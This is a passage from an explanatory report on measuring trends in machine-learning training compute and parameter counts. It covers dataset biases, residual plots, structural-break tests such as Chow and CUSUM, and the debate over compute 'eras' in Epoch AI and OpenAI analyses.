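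However, such errors may never appear as scatter. When a developer doesn't disclose its hardware or utilization, analysts often use values typical of the institution and year, or of comparable models. The resulting estimate tends to land near the trend even if the real model is far from it, so guesswork can make a period look more orderly than it was. Assumptions applied to all models can also be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 of the frontier models in one analysis, and utilization among those rose by about 10% a year. Assuming constant utilization for every model would slightly flatten the trend and add hardly any scatter.

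AI companies have recently become less open about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish, rose from an average of 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists compute among the major gaps in disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. UNU notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while estimates of training compute kept rising. These omissions remove points from the parameter chart, probably many of the highest ones, so both the slope and the scatter of the remaining points may be too low.

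### Selection

The scatter in the early decades depends on which old systems people still remember. Sevilla and colleagues point out that minor papers from many decades ago are harder to find than minor recent ones. A larger sample would therefore add more low-budget models from recent years than from the early decades, and the recent scatter would widen more.

Epoch AI's database has the same imbalance. As of June 2026, it had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 131 language models and 152 vision models from the earlier deep learning years. For the period before 2010, Epoch AI relies on models mentioned in textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search.

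Losing small models can greatly reduce the measured scatter. If the lowest quarter of a normal distribution is missing, the standard deviation of the rest is 27% smaller. A true scatter of 1.5 OOM would then be measured as 1.1, a difference as large as the one between the noisiest and quietest periods in the compute estimates. Different rates of loss could therefore produce that contrast by themselves, or hide a real one. The pre-2010 estimate is already the highest despite the lost papers, so the true scatter in that period may have been higher still.

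The newest data have a similar gap for a different reason. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fits because small models were noticeably missing from that year's entries. The latest year in any download will tend to show too little scatter and too high an average until the smaller models are added.

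The selection of models also depended on judgement. The compilers of the 2021 parameter data admit a bias towards systems they found interesting or impressive, and towards large models whose developers were testing how big a model could be. Sevilla and colleagues also used judgement in their choice of papers since 2020, and Epoch AI's rules still let its staff add models at their discretion. Where a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the one with the most compute, which leaves out many smaller versions.

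The cost rule narrows the range further, because its 1% threshold keeps any model that qualifies on cost alone within about two OOM of the top. Models spread uniformly over two OOM have a standard deviation of 0.58 OOM. As more models qualify through cost and fewer through citations, the scatter of "notable" models will fall even if the models people train are as varied as before.

### What carries over into a forecast

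Differences in budget and domain will persist whichever dataset is used, and the budget gap may grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share of the world total would grow by about 0.12 OOM a year, or half an OOM in four years. Epoch AI doubts that this can last, because the leading companies would eventually use most of the world's compute and could then grow only as fast as chip production.

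Mixture-of-experts models will also continue to add scatter to forecasts of total parameters, though a forecaster can avoid most of it by using active parameters where developers publish them. Estimation errors, lost papers and late entries are artefacts of the dataset, so a forecast of the models that companies will train should leave them out. A forecast that someone will later score against Epoch AI's database has to include them, along with the risk that the notability rules will change again before then.

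## Plotting and testing residuals over time

The residual standard deviation, σ, measures how far models typically lie from a trend line, but not when they lie above or below it. If every model from the 1990s lay above the line and every model from the 2000s below it, σ could be the same as if the residuals' signs were mixed at random. Plotting the residuals against date shows whether they follow a pattern over time or look like noise.

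### Reading the plot

The analyst first fits one line to all the logged values, then plots the residuals against date with a horizontal line at zero. The analyst then moves a window along the dates and checks the centre (mean or median), width (standard deviation) and shape of the residuals in each window, such as whether they form one cluster or two. If a single line with constant noise is the right model, the centre stays near zero and the width and shape do not depend on the date.

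*Applied Econometrics with R* (Kleiber and Zeileis, 2017) uses separate plots to check the centre and width of the residuals. A plot of the residuals against fitted values shows whether the centre stays at zero, and a plot of the square roots of the absolute standardised residuals shows whether the width changes. In a trend fit, the fitted value rises steadily with date, so date can replace it on the horizontal axis.

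| Pattern | What the moving window shows | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Bend | The centre goes from positive to negative and back, or the reverse | The slope changed |
| Step | The centre drifts one way, jumps back, then drifts again | The level shifted |
| Funnel | The width grows or shrinks | The variance changed |
| Two bands | The residuals form two clusters with few points between them | The sample mixes two groups |
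| Long runs of one sign | The centre wanders, with few crossings of zero | Neighbouring models depend on each other |

The residuals in the second row drift because the jump tilts the fitted line. If sizes jump upwards, the line is too steep for the models on either side of the jump, so the residuals fall, jump and fall again.

A bend in the trend also produces long runs of residuals with the same sign, so runs are evidence of dependence only after the analyst has ruled out a bend. Dependence is plausible in this field because laboratories copy each other's designs and try to beat each other's results.

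The models are unevenly spaced in time, which makes it hard to choose a window. The 2022 compute dataset has 19 models from 1952–2009, or one every three years, and 79 from the six years after the start of 2016. A three-year window would contain about one early model and 39 recent ones. A window of ten models would span about 30 years in the early era and nine months in the recent one. Even with ten models, the standard deviation of the residuals has a standard error of about a quarter of its value. A funnel that opens or closes in the early decades may therefore reflect only a few models.

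### An invented example with a kink

Suppose ten models appear one year apart. Their compute grows by 0.2 OOM a year for the first five and by 0.6 OOM a year after that, with a little noise added. Compute is measured in OOM above an arbitrary starting point.

| Year | Logged compute | Residual from one line | Residual from two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.54 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.11 | −0.1 |
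| 3 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −0.38 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | −0.22 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | −0.35 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 2.8 | +0.02 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 3.6 | +0.39 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | +0.26 | −0.1 |

The single line has a slope of 0.43 OOM a year and a high R² of 0.94, but its residuals form a U, with two positive values, then five negative, then three positive. These are three runs of residuals with the same sign. If five positive and five negative residuals came in random order, there would be three or fewer runs about 4% of the time.

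Fitting separate lines to years 1–5 and 6–10 recovers the slopes of 0.2 and 0.6 and removes the U from the residuals. The sum of squared residuals (SSR) falls from 0.964 to 0.14 (0.04 from the first line and 0.10 from the second). The typical residual falls from 0.31 to 0.12 OOM, so most of the apparent scatter around the single line came from the change in slope.

### Tests for changing variance

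The Goldfeld–Quandt test, which Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt published in 1965, compares the scatter at the two ends of the data. The analyst sorts the models by date, often drops some from the middle, fits a separate line to the early and late groups, and computes

F = [SSR₂ / (n₂ − 2)] / [SSR₁ / (n₁ − 2)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models in the groups, and 2 is the number of coefficients in each line. If the errors are normal and independent with equal variance, this ratio follows an F distribution with n₂ − 2 and n₁ − 2 degrees of freedom. For the invented data the ratio is 2.5, but with five models in each group it would have to exceed 9.3 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test can miss a large change in variance when the sample is small.

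The same calculation works for the compute eras, using the scatter estimated from the published R² values. The variance for 1952–2009 is about 2.1 times that for 2010–2016, just below the critical value of about 2.2. The variance for 2016–2022 is about 1.5 times that for 2010–2016, below the critical value of 2.0. Neither difference is significant, and both ratios depend on the guess that dates are evenly spread.

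Pagan and Breusch (1979), in *A Simple Test for Heteroscedasticity and Random Coefficient Variation*, avoid splitting the sample. (Heteroscedasticity is the statistical term for a variance that changes across the data.) As Gundersen (2022) explains in *Breusch–Pagan Test for Heteroscedasticity*, their test runs a second regression on the squared residuals of the first. The analyst divides each squared residual by the average squared residual to get g, then fits a line to g against date. The average of g is 1, so if the variance is constant the second line should be flat at that height. The statistic is half the sum of squares that this line explains:

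LM = ½ Σ(ĝ − 1)²

ĝ is the second line's value at each model's date. With normal errors and a large sample, LM follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when the variance is constant, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A common later variant, which multiplies the number of models by the second regression's R², relaxes the requirement of normal errors.

LM is only 0.19 for the single line's residuals. The test misses the kink because the squared residuals are large at both ends, so a straight line through them is nearly flat. Adding the square of the date to the second regression raises LM only to about 0.6, far below the critical value of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. In a much larger sample, that version could detect the U shape in the squared residuals, but the analyst might then report a changing variance when the trend line is actually missing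 a bend. It therefore makes sense to correct any drift in the residuals' average before testing whether their spread changes.

### A test for drift

The CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) looks for a trend that gradually leaves its earlier path, and doesn't require a suspected date. It uses recursive residuals, which Dufour (1982) describes as standardised one-step-ahead prediction errors. For each model from the third onwards, the analyst fits a line to the earlier models only, forecasts the new one and divides the miss by a factor that allows for uncertainty in the line:

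w = (y − forecast) / √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / S)

Here y is the model's logged value, n is the number of earlier models, t̄ is their average date and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. If the coefficients are stable and the errors are independent with constant variance, the w's average zero and are uncorrelated. The test adds them up in order. After r of the m recursive residuals, the scaled sum is

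C = (w₁ + … + w_r) / (s·√m)

where s is an estimate of their standard deviation. The test rejects stability at the 5% level if C ever leaves the bounds ±0.948 × (1 + 2r/m), which widen from about 0.95 to 2.84.

In the invented data, the forecast for year 4 is exactly right and the other seven are too low by 0.25 to 0.82 OOM. Whether the CUSUM test detects this drift depends on how the software estimates s. The formula in Stata's manual entry for its CUSUM command, *estat sbcusum*, subtracts the average recursive residual before measuring the spread. That gives s = 0.20, and the sum crosses the bound in year 9, four years after the kink. Example code from Estima, which makes the econometrics package RATS, uses the regression's ordinary residual variance. That gives s = 0.35, and the sum ends at 2.3, inside the bound. The second method counts the drift as noise, which makes the drift harder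 to detect. The choice would matter less in a large sample.

Another version of the test adds up the ordinary least-squares residuals, whose running total always ends at zero, and uses a constant 5% bound of 1.358. On the invented data, it reaches only 0.62. Stata cites simulations in which the recursive version is better at finding early breaks and the ordinary version is better at finding late ones.

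A companion test sums the squares of the recursive residuals. Nielsen and Sohkanen (2009) extend it to data with quite general time trends, and Estima describes it as mainly a test of whether the variance is stable. If the variance is constant, the running total should rise at a roughly steady rate. In the example, the first five of the eight squares make up only 20% of the total, instead of the expected 63%. Much of that shortfall comes from the kink, because the old slope keeps producing large residuals after year 5. Changes in slope and variance can therefore each affect the test meant for the other.

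### The Chow test for a known date

If the analyst has a specific date in mind before looking at the data, the usual choice is the test in Chow (1960), *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. It compares the squared residuals of one line with those of two:

F = [(SSR − SSR₁ − SSR₂) / k] / [(SSR₁ + SSR₂) / (n − 2k)]

SSR is for the single line, SSR₁ and SSR₂ are for the two separate lines, n is the total number of models, and k is the number of coefficients per line, here 2. The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the remaining noise. If the two periods share one line and the errors are normal and independent with equal variance, F follows an F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

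For the invented data, F is (0.824 / 2) / (0.14 / 6) = 17.7. The 5% critical value is 5.1, and a value as high as 17.7 would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. That probability is valid only if the break date came from outside the data, such as the release of a new chip. An analyst who picks the date where the residual plot bends has already searched through the possible dates and needs a higher critical value.

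Chow also covers the case where one period has too few models to fit its own line. The test then checks whether those models belong to the existing regression. With only one new model, this amounts to checking whether it falls inside that regression's prediction interval.

#### What unequal variances do to it

The Chow test's denominator pools the squared residuals from both periods, so the larger period dominates the noise estimate. But the uncertainty about a difference in slope often comes mostly from the smaller period. Suppose one period has 40 models with a variance of 1 and the other has 10 models with a variance of 10. The pooled estimate is about (38 × 1 + 8 × 10) / 46 = 2.6, roughly a quarter of the smaller period's variance, so random variation in that period's fitted line can look like a significant break.

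Giles and Lieberman (1991), in *Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test*, calculate how bad this can get. Their bounds apply to a test that is supposed to reject a true single line 5% of the time, whatever the dates of the observations:

| Models in each period | Variance ratio | True rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | The smaller period's variance is ten times larger | 0.1% to 51% |
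| 40 and 10 | The larger period's variance is ten times larger | 0% to 9% |
| 25 and 25 | One variance is ten times the other | 0% to 21% |

A large enough break is still significant under these bounds. Giles and Lieberman test for a shift in 1966 in the relationship between British unemployment and job vacancies, using 30 quarters before it and 15 after. They get an F statistic of 76, compared with 10.4 for the highest critical value in their tables for those sample sizes and a tenfold difference in variance.

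The distortion is usually milder than the bounds. *Another Look at Chow's Test* (2004) finds in simulations that the test is well behaved when the two samples are equal in size and their heteroscedasticity is moderate and takes the same form. The compute data are less favourable, since they include 19 early models and 98 later ones, and the early group is probably noisier. But on the available estimates, the early group's variance is only about 1.5 times the later group's, far below the tenfold ratio in the table.

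#### What replaces it

The most common replacement is a Wald test that gives each period its own variance. Namba (2017), in *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity*, writes the statistic, which Watt proposed in 1979, as

W = (b₁ − b₂)′ [s₁²(X₁′X₁)⁻¹ + s₂²(X₂′X₂)⁻¹]⁻¹ (b₁ − b₂)

The vectors b₁ and b₂ contain each line's intercept and slope, s₁² and s₂² are the residual variances, and the matrices X₁ and X₂ contain a column of ones and a column of dates. A test of the slopes alone divides their difference by its standard error, which in the invented data gives 0.4 / 0.068, or 5.9. The full W is 46, and its large-sample critical value is 6.0.

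That critical value is too low for small samples. Namba simulated periods of 10 and 50 observations without any break and found that a nominal 5% test rejected between 7.5% and 10.6% of the time, depending on the variances. It rejected 9.3% of the time even when the variances were equal. A bootstrap brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.4%. The bootstrap resamples each period's residuals separately, with replacement, and refits the two lines to these residuals alone, so that any difference between the lines is due to chance. It then recomputes W and repeats the process 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of recomputed values that exceed the original W.

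Exact tests also have drawbacks. *Testing for Structural Change in Regression* (Dong, 2004) notes that Jayatissa's test shortens the longer period's set of residuals to match the shorter one. With 19 early models and 98 later ones, an analyst would discard about four-fifths of the later residuals. Weerahandi's test keeps all the data but requires numerical integration.

### Isolated early models

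Least squares pulls the line towards points at the ends of the date range, so the residuals there understate the noise. With ten evenly spaced models, the expected squared residual is 65% of the true noise variance at either end and 90% in the middle. An early model separated from the rest by decades pulls the line even more strongly. Dividing each residual by the square root of the corresponding percentage corrects its expected size but can't add information missing from the fit.

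Recursive residuals have a different weakness. They start from a line through the first two models, and for compute that line has to be extrapolated across years or decades from very little data. To account for this, the formula shrinks early misses more than later ones. In the invented data, it divides the year 3 miss by 2.4 and the year 10 miss by 1.2. Across a gap such as the one before 1980, the divisor can be much larger, so a real change of slope in those years might barely show in the residuals.

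### The parameter-gap simulation

Villalobos and colleagues found that from 2020 on, many language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but almost none fell in between, a gap Derek Jones had noticed earlier. To test whether chance could explain it, they fitted one log-linear trend with a constant residual variance to all 238 models since the 1950s. They then simulated 238 model sizes from this trend, using the real publication dates, and measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. After repeating this 10,000 times, they estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. The probability was 0.02 for the 71 language models alone and 0.23 for models in the "Other" domain.

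The first figure is too small to be a simple count, since the smallest non-zero share that 10,000 simulations can produce is 1 in 10,000. Even if no simulation contained such a gap, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true probability would be about 3 in 10,000. The figure must therefore have been extrapolated beyond the simulated gaps.

It also depends heavily on the assumed variance. The gap is 0.54 OOM wide. As a rough check, suppose the 238 logged sizes come from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The eleventh-largest model would then lie about 1.68 OOM above the mean, and each of the ten larger models would have a 28% chance of being at least 0.54 OOM larger than it. The chance that all ten are is 0.28¹⁰, or 3 in a million. With a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM it is 3 in 10,000, and with 2 OOM it is 2 in 1,000. Counting gaps at other positions would raise these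 probabilities.

The published R² values imply a scatter of about 1.5 orders of magnitude after 2018, and the sizes of all 238 models spread more widely than the residuals do. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore probably too low by a factor of ten or more, even if a single trend line and a single variance were correct. The real sizes do not follow a single normal distribution, so only a new simulation could show whether this is right.

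Assuming a single variance can make the gap look more surprising. If the scatter before 2018 was 0.8 OOM, the low end of its estimated range, the average over both periods would be about 1.2 OOM. Using 1.2 instead of 1.5 in the rough calculation makes the gap look about nine times less likely.

The effect of the single slope is harder to predict. With growth of 0.1 OOM a year before 2018 and 0.9 after it, a line through both periods is too shallow for the recent models. The simulation therefore gives them a narrower range of sizes than they covered, which leaves less room for gaps. But the misfit also inflates the estimated noise, which spreads the simulated models out and at least partly cancels the first error.

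A single model can also change how unlikely the gap looks. Villalobos and colleagues left out a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model because it did not meet their inclusion criteria. Adding it would shrink the widest gap to 0.41 OOM, which is about eight times as likely as the gap without it, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. The gap had already narrowed from 1 OOM to 0.54 by 2022 as new models appeared at its edges.

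The figure of 0.02 for language models is more useful because it doesn't mix domains and is large enough to estimate from 10,000 simulations. It is moderate evidence against independent noise around a single trend. The test still assumes one slope since the 1950s, although language models grew by seven orders of magnitude up to 2018 and by another five in the next four years. The researchers also tested the gap because someone had already spotted it, so any p-value overstates the evidence.

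In a residual plot, this gap would appear as an empty strip sloping downwards, because the gap stays at fixed sizes while the trend line rises. Against the post-2018 line, the strip would fall by 0.9 OOM a year. An analyst looking for two clusters at constant distances from the trend could miss it.

A plot also would not show why the strip is empty. Villalobos and colleagues favour two explanations, but both would leave the same empty strip in the residuals, so the researchers had to look elsewhere for evidence. The first is that training a model above about 20 billion parameters means splitting it across several computing nodes, which takes a fixed amount of extra engineering work that is only worthwhile for a much larger model. Practitioners they wrote to did not mention this threshold as a major factor, which counts against the explanation. The second is that GPT-3 was ten times larger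 than any earlier language model, and later developers either competed with it at a similar size or worked on something else. However, Word2Vec had also been ten times larger than its predecessors and left no gap behind it.

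## What counts as a separate era

A break test can show that a single line fits badly, but not what should replace it. Researchers have used "era" for several different patterns in these data, and each requires a different forecast.

### Four patterns

| Pattern | What changes | How to extrapolate | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of slope | The growth rate | Extend the new slope only | An error that grows every year |
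| Jump in level | The height of the line | Keep the old slope and start from the new height | A constant error, or a slope that is too steep |
| Second group | Some models follow a new line while the rest stay on the old one | Extend the line of the group in question | A line that describes neither group |
| Smooth acceleration | The growth rate, all the time | Extend a curve | A straight line that soon falls behind |

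A change of slope causes the largest errors in an old forecast. Training compute grew by about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year before 2010 and 0.65 a year afterward, so a forecast that kept the earlier slope fell short by another factor of three each year.

A jump in level is easy to mistake for fast growth. If sizes jump by δ OOM midway through L years of evenly spaced data, the least-squares slope is too high by 1.5 × δ/L. A jump of 2 OOM in the middle of 12 years adds 0.25 OOM a year to the slope, so a forecast that uses this slope adds an extra 2 OOM every eight years.

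When a second group appears, the average log compute of all models depends on the mix as well as on growth. If the share of large models rises from zero to 24% and they use 100 times (2 OOM) as much compute as the rest, the average rises by 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 OOM even if neither group grows. On the published fits for 2016–2022, the regular-scale line would also overtake the large-scale line around 2027, so at least one slope has to change before then. Language models have already had a similar change in slope. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) puts the growth of notable language models since mid-2017 at 9.5 times a year, but the ten largest slowed to about 5 times a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of any kind.

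Smooth acceleration can look like a series of eras, because an analyst can cut any upward-bending curve into pieces that are each steeper than the last. Epoch AI raises this possibility for the long record of compute. If acceleration had been steady, the slopes before and after 2010 would imply that the annual growth rate rose by about 0.014 OOM each year. A straight line fitted to the latest 12 years would then be about 0.7 OOM too low five years after that period. But most of the acceleration must have come around 2010, because steady acceleration would imply that compute was shrinking until about 1968, which is implausible. A curve that bends mainly around 2010 is hard to tell from two straight lines.

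### A fast trend and its sudden end

The dispute over compute began with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Amodei and Hernandez fitted one line to about 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. Compute doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, would have given only a 7-fold increase.

Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so their trend line reflects the field's most compute-intensive systems. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that such data describe only the best-resourced projects.

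OpenAI also divided its chart into four eras, based on how people trained models. Few researchers used GPUs before 2012. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. After 2016, new training methods and specialised chips made much larger runs worthwhile. The three periods after 2012 share one trend line with a doubling time of 3.4 months, so a new way of training doesn't necessarily change the growth rate. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959, found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, and described only two eras of compute use.

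The 3.4-month trend was too expensive to last, however well it fit past data. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also concluded that the growth could not continue for long. They projected that the cost of one leading model would pass the whole of US GDP in June 2026, or five months later if compute per dollar doubled every four years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts another slowdown because larger projects take longer to complete and investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step.

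Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To stay on the trend line, a model would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Counting 3.4-month doublings from AlphaGo Zero instead gives a shortfall of about 3,500 times, so the size of the gap depends on where the line starts. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described a milder slowdown, from steep growth through most of the 2010s to slower growth at the start of the 2020s.

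The evidence for a stall consisted of a few very large systems, so a single estimate could matter a great deal. Estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system of 2019, differed by up to a factor of 40. Lyzhov estimated 2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, one reader cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Another reader lowered Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10^22, saying that Lyzhov had mixed up chips and boards.

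### Three eras, two readings

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile these results in 2022 with a larger dataset and three eras.

| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15 with high compute for their time | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | Older headline results | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| Lyzhov | The largest training runs | 2018–2021 | Over 3 years |
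| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 notable models | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

(Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of over two years for 2018–2020. Their own large-scale figure is 9.9, 10.3 or 10.7 months in different tables, which use 16, 20 and 19 models.)

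"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" finds a doubling time of 3.7 months in its own data for OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. This is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so the dataset doesn't contradict the 2018 result. The disagreement is about whether a single trend then slowed or OpenAI had mixed regular-scale models with a separate large-scale trend.

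Compute doubles every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, but only every 5.7 months when the whole decade is treated as a single trend. Both halves can be steeper than the whole only if the level drops between them, which would not happen if the trend had merely slowed. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, a drop by a factor of 20. Given the scatter and the number of models, this drop is about twice the standard error of the difference.

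Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat large-scale models as a separate branch. On that reading, compute for regular-scale models doubles every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it, so their growth barely changes. The slowdown appears in the large-scale branch instead, where the doubling time rises from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The trend line for large-scale models also drops from 3 × 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP between the two periods.

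Sevilla and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a separate large-scale branch to a single trend. The branch accounts better for developments after 2017, when the single trend stopped working, and a sharp increase in funding would explain why it appeared. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because they drew the branch in 2022, after seeing those developments. They also call the three eras one of their more speculative contributions and ask whether the large-scale trend could be noise.

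### When the deep learning era began

Sevilla and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2010 rather than from AlexNet in 2012, because earlier systems had AlexNet's main features. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006, and a network from 2009 had 100 million parameters. Others built networks in 2010 with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Speech researchers also came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

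Starting the later era in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes its slope and shortens the earlier era's doubling time only from 21.3 to 19.6 months. However, it makes the change look more abrupt. The later trend line starts about 5 times higher than the earlier one ends if the break is in 2010, and about 30 times higher if it is in 2012. Much of that extra jump probably comes from placing the break too late. If growth sped up in 2010, the faster line would be about 10 times higher than the slower one by 2012.

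Whichever date is right, this is the best-supported change of slope in the compute data. The 95% intervals for the doubling time are 16 to 31 months before 2010 and 5.0 to 6.2 months after it. The later era shows no sign of further acceleration, since growth was 0.68 orders of magnitude a year in 2010–2016 and 0.54 in 2016–2022. Steady acceleration would have raised the growth rate by about 0.08, but both slopes are too uncertain to rule it out.

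### The 2018 break in parameters

Villalobos and colleagues find a separate break in parameter counts in mid-2018, almost three years after the proposed branch in compute. Growth rose from 0.1 to 0.9 OOM a year. They suggest this happened because interest shifted towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Before the break, parameter counts grew at about 0.1 OOM a year in every domain. Afterwards, growth sped up most in language and "other" models, was moderate in vision and slowed in games, so part of the change in the overall slope comes from the mix of domains.

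They think two groups may describe the years after 2018 better than one line. In a four-year forecast, the single line implies growth by a factor of about 2,800, the line for models below 20 billion parameters implies a factor of 64, and the flat line for models above 70 billion implies no growth.

Villalobos and colleagues warn that splitting a small sample by both date and size risks overfitting. A fixed size limit also flattens the slopes. Suppose all the models belong to one bell-shaped population whose average size rises over time. As that average rises from two standard deviations below the 70-billion-parameter floor to the floor itself, the average size of the models above the floor rises only 15% to 27% as fast. Growth of 0.86 OOM a year would then look like 0.13 to 0.23, which overlaps the interval for the upper group's slope (−0.4 to 0.2). A flat line above the gap is therefore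 weak evidence that the largest models had stopped growing. The gap itself is better evidence for two groups, since a size limit alone would not create it.

### Testing the large-scale branch

In the compute data, Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models for their unusually large residuals. This choice guarantees a gap between those models and the rest, even if all the models come from one population.

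The size of that gap follows from the normal distribution. Cut a bell curve at z standard deviations above its mean, and call the share above the cut p and the height of the curve at the cut φ(z). The upper part then has an average of φ(z)/p, and the lower part has an average of −φ(z)/(1 − p), both in standard deviations. At the paper's threshold of z = 0.76, p is 0.22 and φ(z) is 0.30:

Upper average = 0.299 / 0.224 = 1.34

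Lower average = −0.299 / 0.776 = −0.39

The averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart. With the estimated scatter of 1.35 OOM for 2016–2022, that is 2.3 OOM, within the 2 to 3 OOM that Sevilla and colleagues report. The gap therefore can't count as evidence for a real branch. There may still be one, and it would itself have widened the scatter to 1.35 OOM.

#### Other thresholds

Sevilla and colleagues point out that the branch's doubling time hardly changes when they move the threshold. The same would be true of a single population, because a cut at a fixed number of standard deviations rises with the trend and leaves the upper part with the same slope.

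The number of models near the threshold is more informative, because few models should lie there if the two groups are distinct. Many do, since lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds 12 of the 83 models to the large-scale group, while a bell curve would add about 6. Sevilla and colleagues themselves name 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group.

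#### A different slope

A difference in slope would be better evidence, because splitting one population with constant scatter in the same way gives parallel lines. For 2016–2022, the doubling time is 10.7 months for large-scale models and 5.9 months for regular-scale ones, and the intervals just touch at 7.9 months. The gap between the two lines narrows from 3.1 to 1.5 OOM. A single population could produce this only if its scatter halved over those six years, from about 1.8 to 0.9 OOM.

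Sevilla and colleagues say the slower growth of large-scale models may be noise. They also suggest the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the engineering difficulty of very large runs, limited budgets and large models that companies never disclosed as possible causes. The slower pace does not seem to have lasted. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOM a year, about twice the slope Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale models.

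#### The jump in spending

A jump in corporate spending would give the branch a cause outside the compute data, but the often-quoted $35 million for AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence of such a jump. Carey notes that the final run would have cost that much at Google's public cloud prices, and estimates Google's own cost at around $3 million, which is less than the $4.6 million estimated for GPT-3.

Broader cost estimates don't settle whether there was a jump in 2015. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) finds that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but a series that starts in 2016 can't show a jump in 2015. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* gives growth of 0.51 OOM a year for June 2009 to July 2022 and 0.2 OOM a year for a series that starts in October 2015. Those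 rates could fit either a jump followed by slower growth or a slowdown without a jump.

#### The abrupt start

The branch starts abruptly partly because Sevilla and colleagues applied their threshold only to models from 2016 onwards. If all the models came from a single population, about four of the 20 from 2010–2016 would also have passed it.

Record-setting models give a fairer test because nobody has to choose a threshold for them. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the trend line through the 2009–2016 records ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and the line through the later records starts at 10^21, about 2.5 OOM higher. Some of this gap is growth between one record and the next. Records also rise when there are more models, but going from 20 models to 79 would raise the expected maximum by only about 0.75 OOM. The compute used in the largest training runs therefore probably jumped around 2015–2016,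 although the two lines are fitted to only seven and nine models. Such a jump can happen without a separate group of models that keeps its own growth rate afterwards.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

These two systems largely determine which kind of change the record-setters show. Without them, the level jumps but the slope stays about the same, with a doubling time of 7.2 months before 2016 and 7.5 months after. Including them lengthens the later doubling time to 8.5 months. Removing them also increases the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because four later models then count as records.

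The paper is inconsistent about how much difference the two systems make. Its table gives doubling times of 8.5 and 7.5 months, but its text describes the trend with both systems included as "noticeably slower, with a one-year doubling time". The table looks more reliable, because its start and end values, 4 × 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, imply a doubling time of about nine months over six years. The uncertainty is larger than the discrepancy, since the interval with both systems included runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

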